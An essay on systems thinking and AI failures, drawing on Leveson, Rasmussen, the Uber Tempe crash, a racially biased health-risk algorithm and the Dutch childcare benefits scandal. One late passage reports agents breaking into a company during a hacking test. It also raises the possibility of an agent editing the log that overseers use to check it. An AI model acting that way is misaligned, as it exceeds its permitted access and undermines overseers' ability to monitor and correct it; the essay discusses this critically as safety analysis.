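# Systems thinking applied to AI failures

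## What systems thinking is and how it reached AI

Systems thinking explains accidents and other failures by how the parts of a system act on one another, and under what rules and pressures. Sociologists and engineers developed it from the 1980s onward by studying nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has applied it to artificial intelligence, where they think safety work has focused too much on the trained model.

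An invented case shows the difference. A city housing office pays rent support to tenants below an income limit, and its software reads their payslips and flags anyone who earns more. One tenant is a cleaner whose employer prints her earnings for the year to date next to her pay for the month. The software returns the larger number as her monthly wage. The caseworker, who has four minutes for each file, sees a red label, "over income limit", without the figure behind it. He refuses the claim, and the tenant falls behind on her rent and loses her flat.

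The model misread a number on a payslip, and one repair is to train it on more kinds of payslip. A systems account also explains how that error could lead to someone losing her home. The caseworker could catch the mistake only by opening the scanned payslip, and the four-minute target left no time for that. The office manager had set the target because caseworkers almost never overruled the software, which she took as a sign that it was accurate. But they almost never overruled it because they had no time to check, so the rate would have been nearly as low with a much worse model.

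### The terms

A *model* is just the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. Here, it turns a picture of a payslip into a wage. The *AI system* is the model plus the software, data, tools and interface through which people use it, including the scanner, the rule that compares the wage with the limit, and the caseworker's screen. The *ecosystem* is the AI system plus the people and organisations that design, deploy and oversee it, and the incentives and rules they work under. In the housing office, that includes the caseworker, the manager and her target, the company that sold the software, and the tenant's right of appeal. A *component* is any single technical, human or organisational part of the ecosystem.

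Researchers define "system" differently, which explains some apparent disagreements. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) define "AI system" to include the whole ecosystem, including review procedures, staff incentives, and political and economic forces. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 defines a system more narrowly, as one or more models combined with parts such as a user interface or a content filter. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) objects that such a narrow definition excludes remedies such as training requirements, work protocols and bans. Safety researchers often say "sociotechnical system" where others say "ecosystem".

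A *loss* is an outcome the people concerned want to prevent, such as the wrongful refusal or the eviction that followed. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. In the housing office, the hazard is that a refusal can go out based on an income figure nobody has checked. This hazard was present in every file for months before the cleaner applied, and would have been even if the model had read every payslip correctly until then. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) advises analysts to draw the system's boundary around conditions that designers have some control over. The office can't control whether a tenant has savings to fall back on, but it can control whether it sends a refusal that nobody has checked.

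An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, here the refusal of this claim. If the caseworker had happened to open the scan before the letter went out, this would have been a *near miss*. A *contributing factor* is a condition that made the incident possible or more likely but was not enough to cause it alone. The four-minute target is one, because it did no harm on most files. The misreading is another, since a caseworker who saw the figure would probably have questioned whether a cleaner earned fourteen thousand a month.

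### From Perrow to Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. In such systems, he argued, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, however good the management. He therefore rejected the habit of blaming disasters on a broken part or a careless operator, and recommended radically redesigning such technologies or abandoning them.

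James Reason, a psychologist at Manchester, offered a more hopeful account in 1990. He likened an organisation's defences to a row of Swiss cheese slices whose holes shift and change size. An accident happens when the holes briefly line up. He also distinguished active failures, such as a nurse giving the wrong drug, from latent ones, such as two drugs in similar packaging on the same shelf, which may lie dormant for months. Accidents are not inevitable in Reason's model, as they are in Perrow's, because an organisation can always close a hole or add a slice.

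Kroll and colleagues count the Swiss cheese model among the older ideas that safety science had to move beyond, because it assumes that failures occur at random. That assumption affects how much protection several checks appear to give. If three checks each miss one error in ten, and they miss independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If one staff cut weakens all three, an error that gets past the first is more likely to get past the others, and in the worst case one error in ten gets through. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, cites the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, site of the 1984 gas disaster. It had many layers of defence, but economic pressure, poor maintenance and flawed design undermined them, and the plant had switched off its protective refrigeration. This objection applies more to the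 diagram than to Reason's theory, since a latent failure such as understaffing can open holes in several slices at once, and some later versions of the diagram show underlying causes behind each hole. However, the diagram still does not explain why the holes would grow.

In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained how organisations move towards accidents over time. He arranged the people who control a dangerous activity in levels, from government down to the work itself. An organisation works between three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Pressure to save money and effort pushes it away from the first two and towards the third. This gradual movement of normal practice towards danger, in steps that each look acceptable, is called *drift*. Rasmussen rejected explanations built on the triggering event. Investigators often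 name that event as the *root cause*, the factor they expect to correct to prevent the same kind of incident. He wrote that if it were removed, another cause would very likely set off the accident at another time. His AcciMap diagram sets out the contributing factors at each level.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson turned these ideas into an engineering model called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation imposes constraints on the level below and needs feedback about whether they hold. A loss follows when constraints are missing or nobody enforces them. Safety is then an *emergent property*, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and cannot be determined by examining any part alone. Leveson adopted Perrow's idea of the "system accident", in which every component may work as designed, and rejected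 the chain of events as the basic way to explain accidents.

Leveson's best argument against explaining accidents as chains of events comes from the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of the Rozo radio beacon. He then typed R into the flight computer, which used R for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them, including the pilot's failure to verify the new course, a chart that identified the beacon differently from the computer, gaps in the airline's training, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each is logically enough to account for the sequence, so the choice of one may reveal more about the investigator than about the crash. Explaining an AI failure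 by saying that the model was wrong is also a choice of one explanation among several.

Leveson and Perrow still disagree about adding controls. Perrow expected them to make a system more complex and therefore riskier. Leveson's own paper contains evidence for his worry: in flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft, every software problem came from the system that managed the backups, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. According to Kroll and colleagues, her answer is that a new control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Redesign is even better when it removes the hazard, because it reduces both risk and complexity. In the housing office, a second reviewer with the same screen and the same four minutes would add another layer of review but very little safety. Software that could recommend approvals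 but never refusals would remove the hazard, though the office might then pay some claims it should not.

### The move into AI

Meanwhile, AI researchers had developed their own vocabulary, centered on the model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a much-cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, sorted accidents by where the technical design process went wrong. Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of its categories with real cases in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper from 2020.

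One was the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck her as she crossed the road. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the test driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could review their drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe report that the Board declared the company's inadequate safety culture the official cause. Dobbe is more careful in a 2022 chapter, writing that the Board named the driver's role as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. In both accounts, the Board's findings included a lack of supervision, which a list of model errors would leave out.

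In another case, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. Because privacy law kept patient records out of reach, the tool drew on official guidelines and journal studies. When a new drug changed lung cancer treatment, based on a trial that included only four lung cancer patients, the tool's recommendations did not change. The programme closed before any doctor was confident enough to use the tool on actual patients. A few chosen cases like these can show that the model-centred categories leave something out, but not how often it matters.

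Dobbe's 2022 chapter then applied the full safety engineering approach to AI, taking seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* and pairing each with a practical method. His most serious example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Dobbe argues that the system relied on illegitimate inputs and that its model didn't account for how a false accusation would affect a family.

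Terren (2025) brought the argument to a policy audience in May with *Beyond Safe Models*. He called for "safe ecosystems" and complained that the EU's AI Act puts a multinational with its own lawyers and audit procedures in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with little capacity for oversight. The essay is an opinion piece without new data, and one of its examples fits its thesis poorly. In that example, a hiring tool ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, a bias it had inherited from past hiring decisions. Terren denies that this was a technical failure, but a critic could fairly reply that a model that has learned to rank women lower is faulty.

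Kroll and colleagues make the broadest case, drawing on disasters from Chernobyl to the Boeing 737 MAX. They find the same organisational habits in AI development, including constantly rushing, suppressing bad news and leaving operators to take the blame. They also describe a healthcare model that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Because American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how ill those patients were. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP, which was developed for systems that engineers specify step by step, will work as well for models that learn their behaviour from data.

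### What systems thinking does not claim

Systems thinking accepts that models can fail. Leveson writes that her approach extends the old assumptions about accidents rather than discarding them, and that component failures still need control. Kroll and colleagues call component testing necessary but insufficient. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The Safety Board found that the car's system could not identify a lorry crossing its path. Any honest account of the crash has to include that limitation, but there is disagreement over whether it is a sufficient explanation.

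A systems explanation also has to show how causes affect one another. In the housing office, the target kept caseworkers from looking closely at files, so they seldom overruled the software, so the manager saw no reason to change the target. A list of what went wrong (an odd payslip, a bare red label, too little time, a misleading statistic), with a separate repair for each, would miss this loop. As long as the loop continues, better training on payslips protects only people with payslips, and the next unfamiliar document, perhaps a self-employed tenant's invoices, will be mishandled in the same way. Giving caseworkers unlimited time on a random tenth of the files would let the manager find out how often the software is wrong, which nobody in the office knows.

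## Why a sound model can be part of an unsafe system

Suppose the housing office runs that check and finds that its software is right about 98 files in every hundred. The manager now knows how accurate the model is, but not how many tenants will wrongly lose their support, because that depends on what her caseworkers do with the other two files. Systems thinkers generalise from cases like this that no test of a model alone can establish that the system around it is safe. This claim holds better for some failures than for others.

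### Emergence, and why reliable does not mean safe

Leveson calls safety an emergent property because it depends on how the parts interact. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), a blog essay, quotes her example of a machine whose power must never be on while its access door is open. An engineer can test the power switch and the door latch ten thousand times each and find no fault in either. Neither test covers the rule, which concerns the combination of the two.

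Writers differ on how strong a claim this is. According to the same essay, Leveson holds that no one can reduce a system's higher-level properties to those of its components. Kroll and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a property is emergent if it has a short description at the level of the whole and a needlessly complicated one at the level of the parts. The machine fits this definition, since anyone who knows the switch, the door and the wiring between them can work out whether the power cuts off in time. The argument that AI testers leave out the connections between components needs only this weaker definition.

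Safety also differs from reliability, which is a component's tendency to do its specified job every time. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that employees can reliably meet a production goal while compromising safety. Conversely, Kroll and colleagues cite research on organisations that stay safe with equipment they know is unreliable, because their staff actively manage its limits. Below, a "sound" model means one that reliably does what its developers specified.

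### The argument, premise by premise

Whether a model's output is harmful depends on how it is used. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) illustrates this with phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment is ordinary office email if the attachment is a spreadsheet, but an attack if it is malware. The model that writes the email has no access to the attachment, so a developer who wanted to rule out phishing emails entirely would have to stop the model from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses.

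They make exceptions for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and for memorised copyrighted text, which they put in the same group. They also write mainly about misuse and expect their argument to apply "less strongly" to accidents. Extending it to accidents therefore needs separate support, which the other two premises are meant to provide.

The second premise is that how a component is used depends on the system's other components. Kroll and colleagues report that when Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. Fatal crashes followed. The subsystem's record in the tanker was weak evidence of its safety in the airliner, which had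 different pilots with different information.

The third premise is that those other components change in response to the model. The housing office's four-minute target is an example, because the model's apparent success worsened the checks meant to catch its mistakes.

Kroll and colleagues treat a safety claim as a claim that no loss will occur in any state of the system and its environment that the analysts foresaw. A test of a model varies the inputs and records the outputs. Because it does not vary the caseworker's time, the manager's target or the layout of the screen, it cannot support a claim about what happens when those change. Even a test of the model together with its reviewers goes out of date, because the reviewers will behave differently after six months.

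A sceptic could object that this argument depends mostly on its definition of safety. If safety means no loss in any foreseen state, hardly any test of anything could establish it, and Kroll and colleagues accept that nobody can prove safety absolutely. The practical question is how wrong a conclusion drawn from a model test is likely to be.

### A reviewer who stops looking

The following figures are invented. The housing office's model errs in 2% of files. A caseworker reviews every file and catches 90% of the errors, so 10% of them get through:

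0.02 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.002, or 0.2% of files.

After months of mostly correct output, the caseworker looks less closely and catches only 40%:

0.02 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.012, or 1.2% of files.

The number of uncaught errors in 10,000 files has risen from 20 to 120, even though the model is the same. Anyone who retested the model would find the same 2% error rate and report that nothing had changed.

The same formula shows what an upgrade can and can't do.

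| Model errs in | Caseworker catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of files | 90% | 0.2% |
| 2% of files | 40% | 1.2% |
| 1% of files | 40% | 0.6% |
| 1% of files | 80% | 0.2% |

If the model makes half as many errors but the caseworker catches only 40% of them, three times as many errors go uncaught as at the start. The last row shows the break-even point, where the caseworker catches 80%. If a better model makes the caseworker relax from catching 90% to catching less than 80%, the office does worse than it did with the old model. The manager could test whether this happens by slipping files with known errors into the pile and counting how many the caseworker finds.

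There is good reason to expect caseworkers to relax somewhat when software makes the decisions. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* examined the practice of having a machine do the work and a person step in when it fails. Kroll and colleagues cite her for the finding that people are generally ineffective in this role. Someone who isn't actively in control becomes complacent and loses track of what is going on, which makes it hard to take over in an emergency. For example, a caseworker who approves the software's decisions can go a whole week without looking at a payslip, whereas she would have to find the income figure for every claim she decided herself.

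Defenders of model testing respond to the arithmetic by pointing out that if the caseworker only removes errors and never adds any, the share that gets through can't exceed the model's own 2%. If the model's error rate fell to one in a million, her attention would hardly matter. This is right for a narrow task with stable inputs, and it is a good reason to keep improving models. But the limit holds only while the files resemble those in the test, and a change in the rules could bring in a new kind of applicant overnight. The error rate also includes only what the developers counted as errors, so a model can score perfectly while answering the wrong question.

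### The health-care algorithm

A real case of that kind comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to select patients for extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The software, mentioned earlier for using spending as a stand-in for medical need, estimated each patient's future health costs and converted the estimate into a risk score. Patients with high scores could get extra care, and those with the lowest scores were screened out.

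Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with how ill the patients were and found that, at the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. They estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half. According to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides written in the voice of Obermeyer's team, Black patients make up 18% of patients fast-tracked for help and would make up 47% if the bias were removed.

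Yet the model did what its developers had designed it to do, predicting costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later paper on finding such biases. If one of two equally ill patients sees a specialist every month and the other can't get time off work to go, a perfect forecast of their costs ranks the second patient lower. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its intended purpose. This model would have passed verification because it predicted costs as specified, but failed validation because its rankings didn't reflect how much care patients needed.

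The case seems to fit the systems argument well, but it also supports the best objection to it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* classifies the fault as "label bias", the use of a biased stand-in for what the model ought to predict, and places it at the stage of model definition and design. On this view the model was defective from the start, and every hospital that bought it also got the defect. The SCAN slides put the software's reach at 70 million American patients a year. The harm did not depend on a hospital having a tired reviewer or a bad target. The most efficient repair was to choose a better measure of need, retrain the model, and send every customer the new version. Asking each hospital to compensate for a biased score would have been slower and much less certain to work.

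*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study examined one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that its authors said the findings might not apply elsewhere. The 70 million figure counts patients the software covered, not patients harmed. Still, Obermeyer and colleagues' abstract describes using cost to stand for need as an "industry-wide approach", so the same mistake could well have occurred in competing products.

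The objection shows that a fault can lie in a model and that the model can be the right place to repair it. It is a weaker defence of testing models in isolation. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias using scores and health records, without observing any nurses or hospital managers, so in one sense theirs was a model test. But they compared the scores with illness, whereas a test of the model's stated task would have compared them with cost. To choose illness, they had to know two facts about the ecosystem: that hospitals would use the score to ration care, and that Black patients' spending understated their needs.

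### The Uber crash

The 2018 death in Tempe is a different kind of test because the software was not sound. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before briefly choosing "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane, although she was walking steadily into the car's path.

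The software predicted 1.2 seconds before impact that the car would hit a woman. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the car gave its driver no warning. When the delay ended, it was too late to avoid the woman, and for that situation the engineers had specified only an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

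The NTSB looked beyond the labels, and one of its findings is close to the systems argument. It found that because the software was still in development and everyone expected it to fail sometimes, the danger from its limits depended on the safeguards around it. Uber had removed two of these safeguards. It switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, and in the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to log unusual events, and one-person crews let the company run more cars.

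Each decision may have looked reasonable at the time. The engineers could justify delaying braking because a driver was there to deal with emergencies, and the managers could justify removing the second crew member because the tablet simplified the work. Together, these decisions left one person with more to do and no warning when the software had a problem.

The driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB's text confirms Dobbe's account of the official cause, which was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software. Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also listed two other contributing factors, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient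 oversight of self-driving tests.

Kroll and colleagues use the driver, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide, to illustrate the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, a human operator can absorb the blame for the failure of a larger system over which that person may have had little control. Elish's analysis of Air France flight 447, which Kroll and colleagues quote, shows how testing components one at a time can produce this result. Regulators certify the autopilot but not its interaction with the pilot. If the autopilot does nothing that its certification counts as a malfunction, the pilot is left to take the blame for an accident.

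The "crumple zone" idea fits the Uber driver only partly, because she had more control than the phrase suggests. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of the pedestrian for the full 5.6 seconds, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Company policy banned phones, and Arizona law bans watching television at the wheel. But the NTSB also called long periods of distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, which is Bainbridge's point. Uber knew that drivers were breaking the phone rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its infrequent checks of in-car video caught 18 drivers doing so, and it dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash. Her responsibility doesn't reduce the company's, and replacing her with another lone driver would have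 left the same problem in place.

Critics of the systems view can point to the changes Uber made to its software after the crash. The new version kept an object's history when the label changed, treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possibility, and braked without the delay. When Uber simulated the crash with this version, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began to brake more than four seconds before it, and did not hit her. If the simulation is right, better software alone would have saved her life. This is strong evidence that component quality matters, even though Uber ran the simulation itself.

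The simulation is weaker evidence that the software was all that needed repair. Uber had introduced the delay to prevent false alarms, and it reported no increase in them after the change. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from a previous maximum of 45. It remained unknown whether the car could brake without delay at the old speed and still avoid needless emergency stops. Uber also restored the second crew member and the factory-fitted braking. Those measures would help if the software mislabeled a different object, a case the simulation does not cover.

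### Can safety ever be a property of a model?

Both cases are compatible with Cullen's (2024) reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. Cullen agreed with several of their points but objected to ruling out any level of intervention in advance. He argued that safety is sometimes a model property in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Other interventions belong at the level of the AI system or the setting where people use it, and choosing among them takes skill.

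Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly asking where safety can be judged, and they answer that judging it requires knowledge of the context. Cullen is asking where to fix problems, so much of this dispute disappears once the two questions are separated. Someone can consistently hold that only the hospital setting revealed the bias in the cost-based score and that the vendor should have fixed it in the model.

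In a correction to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor come close to conceding that a model can be a sensible place for a safeguard even when it lacks context. They had first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent among the exceptions to their rule, as content that is harmful in any context. A reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the subject consented, so the example fits the rule. They agreed, but added that many developers reasonably refuse to let a model generate any nude images, and can enforce this in the model. This safeguard is sensible because refusing all such requests inconveniences legitimate users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

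These writers agree more than their titles suggest. Kroll and colleagues accept that models need testing, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it is useful to test models and to align them, meaning to make them pursue the goals their developers intend. They still disagree about how much of the available money and talent should go to models and how much to everything around them. None of the arguments so far can settle that, because the answer depends on which failures do the most damage.

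### Risk "from AI"

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from inventions that do not yet exist, especially when they distract from how risk arises in real systems. They cite research by Ahmed and colleagues that describes people worried about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) as a well-organised community with a narrow set of technical solutions. They also argue that when complex software does something unexpected, the surprise reflects how poorly people understood it and is not evidence of new capabilities.

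The complaint about attention has some merit. A regulator with ten inspectors can't send them everywhere, and the patients in the health-care study were already losing out. But a community's worry can be correct whatever its critics think of its habits. The dismissal is also hard to reconcile with the systems argument, whose third premise is that components change in response to one another. The model is a component too, so the premise allows influence in both directions between it and the rest of the system.

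A model that returns a wage or a risk score influences events through people, such as the manager who reads the statistics and changes the target. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as running programs, sending messages or moving files, and some of those actions can directly alter the conditions of its own supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the model had no access to the attachment, but an agent that chooses the target, writes the email and builds the malicious page has access to the whole plan. A disposition to refuse such work would therefore prevent harm that it could not prevent when the model wrote only the email.

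Safety is not a property of the agent alone. The agent also needs network access, credentials and permissions, and people decide whether to grant them. But how it uses that access depends on the agent, and the more it can do without further human action, the more of the outcome its behavior explains. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) criticized many proposed regulations for failing to address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. One such reality is that a capable agent can do damage during development, whereas product rules usually focus on what happens once customers have the product.

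Refusing to consider hypothetical failures is also in tension with Kroll and colleagues' own advice. Their first lesson from past disasters is that organisations underestimate risk, partly because they can't imagine what might go wrong. They recommend the *premortem*, in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and works out why. It is fair to exclude vague hypotheticals, since a premortem is only useful if the team names the system, the loss and a path from one to the other.

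*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) takes both concerns seriously. It warns that as assistants act more autonomously, misinterpreted instructions become more likely to cause accidents. It also criticises existing evaluations for concentrating on the model and missing how assistants perform among people, other AI systems and institutions. An analyst who applied both points to the housing office would ask how the caseworkers treat the software's decisions. If the office replaced the software with an agent, she would also ask whether the agent could close a file before anyone had read it, or edit the log that the manager uses to check its work.

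## Deciding what belongs to the ecosystem

An analyst who asks about the caseworkers, the manager and the log has already decided that they are part of the system she is studying. Every systems analysis begins by drawing such a boundary. She cannot identify anything outside it as a cause, so her choice of boundary shapes the findings before she reads any files.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Dobbe's most serious example, shows how large the effect can be. The tax authority made parents it wrongly accused of fraud repay their benefit, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. From 2013, it used a risk model to help choose which families to check. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

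### One scandal, four boundaries

In *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives examined what ministers and the most senior officials had known. The House had excluded from the committee's task lower-ranking officials, the tax authority's blacklists, and its use of risk profiles that included nationality. The committee found that ministers had received warnings without grasping how serious they were, and that two ministries had each left the problem to the other.

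In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) examined only how the tax authority handled applicants' nationality. It found that using nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory, and held the minister of Finance responsible. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International concentrated on the model, which it called a small but important part of the scandal, and concluded that the tax authority had engaged in racial profiling. In 2024, a later committee investigated how the government fights fraud and how this affects citizens, and faulted all three branches of government (House of Representatives, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*).

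These findings are compatible, but they call for different fixes. Acting only on the data-protection findings would mean removing nationality from the model, but the families it then selected would still have faced the same repayment demands.

The boundary also affected how big the problem looked. In 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on a single case involving 232 families, and officials continued to treat it as isolated until 2019. According to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by mid-2021.

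Who draws the boundary also matters. When the House set the 2020 committee's task, it left out its own role, asking the committee only to mention that role where it was prominent. The committee nevertheless criticised parliament for passing an inflexible law and the courts for upholding its harsh application. The data-protection authority also moved its boundary. It started from a tip about dual nationality and widened its inquiry after visiting the tax authority's offices in April 2019. The tax authority had assured it in 2017 that nationality played no part in selecting applicants for extra checks, but the director of benefits withdrew that statement in the month of the visit. Analysts should therefore treat their first boundary as provisional and record why they move it.

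### Pipeline, supply chain and context of use

People who look beyond the model often stop at something smaller than the ecosystem. Some stop at the *pipeline*, the sequence of technical steps from collecting data to training, testing and running a model. The Dutch pipeline began with old applications labelled correct or incorrect and ended with a risk score for each new one. An engineer could map every step without learning what happened to a family with a high score. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to break AI systems down this way, but they don't do so because their analysis does not depend on it.

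The *supply chain* is the set of organisations that provide the parts. The population register, for instance, supplied the tax authority with applicants' nationality, including, until January 2014, any second nationality of Dutch citizens. An analyst of the supply chain would check whether the data were accurate and whether the register could lawfully share them, but would have no particular reason to ask why the tax authority's fraud investigators wanted the data.

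The *context of use* comes closer, since it covers who uses the system, where and for what purpose. But descriptions of context usually treat it as a fixed background, whereas the parts of an ecosystem change one another, as happened with the housing office's four-minute target. Terren makes this point about deployment, where choices in each area shape the others.

### Two accounts of what lies inside

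Kroll and colleagues give what they call an intentionally broad definition of the ecosystem. It lists eight technical items, ranging from data collection and the choice of input features to user interfaces, logs and benchmarks. It also lists eight human and organisational items, including how people formulate the problem, which metrics they choose, who approves the system, how the organisation buys it, and what incentives and beliefs surround it.

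Terren instead names four features of a deployment ecosystem that can increase or reduce risk:

- *Incentive alignment*: whether the institution puts the public good ahead of goals such as profit or cutting costs.
- *Contextual readiness*: whether it has the legal safeguards, technology, skills and resilience to manage the risks.
- *Institutional accountability and power transparency*: whether responsibility is clear, people can challenge decisions, and outsiders can see who benefits and who bears the risk.
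- *Adaptive oversight*: whether anyone watches for effects that nobody foresaw at the start, and responds to them.

For someone inspecting the Dutch tax authority, Terren's features would be quicker to use. They direct attention to its savings target, its inadequate computer system before 2011, its refusal to tell parents which document was missing, and the warnings that changed nothing. But they concern the institution that deploys a system, so they could miss earlier choices, such as the decision that the model should consider whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Kroll and colleagues' inventory covers that decision under both problem formulation and input features. But the inventory is so broad, ending with "political-economic forces", that it gives little help in deciding what to leave out.

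Kroll and colleagues' rule is that an analysis should include as much of a system's development, operation and management as it needs to assess the paths to defined losses. The analyst therefore has to choose the loss before drawing the boundary. If the loss is that the tax authority singled out a family partly because of its nationality, the boundary can be fairly tight, because the loss is complete once the model has selected the family. If the loss is that a family went into debt over a missing signature, the analysis also has to include the repayment rules, the courts and the law.

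### An AcciMap of the Dutch case

Rasmussen's AcciMap is a diagram with the loss at the bottom and government at the top. Here, the loss is the debt of a family that had committed no fraud. The analyst starts with the events just before the loss and asks what made each of them possible or more likely. She puts each factor on the level of whoever controlled it and draws an arrow down to whatever it affected. Versions differ in their number of levels, but five are enough here.

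| Level | What goes there | The Dutch case |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and cabinet | Laws, budgets, political priorities | The 2005 benefits law, the campaign against fraud |
| Ministries and courts | Bodies that direct or check the organisation | Social Affairs, Finance, the Council of State |
| Management | Rules, targets, staffing | The "all or nothing" rule, the savings target, the objections procedure |
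| Staff and software | The daily work | The risk model, the caseworkers |
| Events | What happened to the people harmed | Suspended payments, repayment demand, debt |

**Events.** The tax authority paid the childcare benefit in advance and calculated the final amount later. If it found an error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, it reclaimed the whole year's benefit. In an invented example, a family that had received €10,000 and still owed its childminder €300 of its own contribution would have to repay the full €10,000, although it had already spent the money on childcare. The poorest parents faced the largest demands, since the benefit covered up to 96% of their costs.

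Parents whom the tax authority labelled as suspected of malice or gross negligence could not get a repayment plan suited to their income. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, about €417 a month in this example, or risk losing their car or home. The House of Representatives committee cites a random check which suggested that 94% of these labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. Amnesty International, citing the committee, reports that the tax authority applied the label automatically to people who owed more than €3,000. However, the committee had a 2016 memo proposing such a rule but did not know what had become of the proposal, so a careful analyst would mark that factor as uncertain.

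The model scored each application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a caseworker, suspending payment in the meantime. The caseworker was not told why a score was high. The model therefore influenced whose mistakes caseworkers found, so one family could lose a year's benefit over a missing signature that went unnoticed in another family's application.

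The Dutch government replied to Amnesty International that the data-protection authority had not found that caseworkers ended benefits because of nationality. Amnesty International answered that it had never claimed this. Its complaint was that non-Dutch applicants were more likely to have their applications sent to a caseworker in the first place.

An arrow may also run in the other direction, from the "all or nothing" rule to the model. The model learned from earlier applications labelled correct or incorrect. If those labels included decisions caseworkers made under the rule, the model would have learned to pick out families who made trivial mistakes. An analyst could draw this hypothesis as a dotted line until someone had checked the training data.

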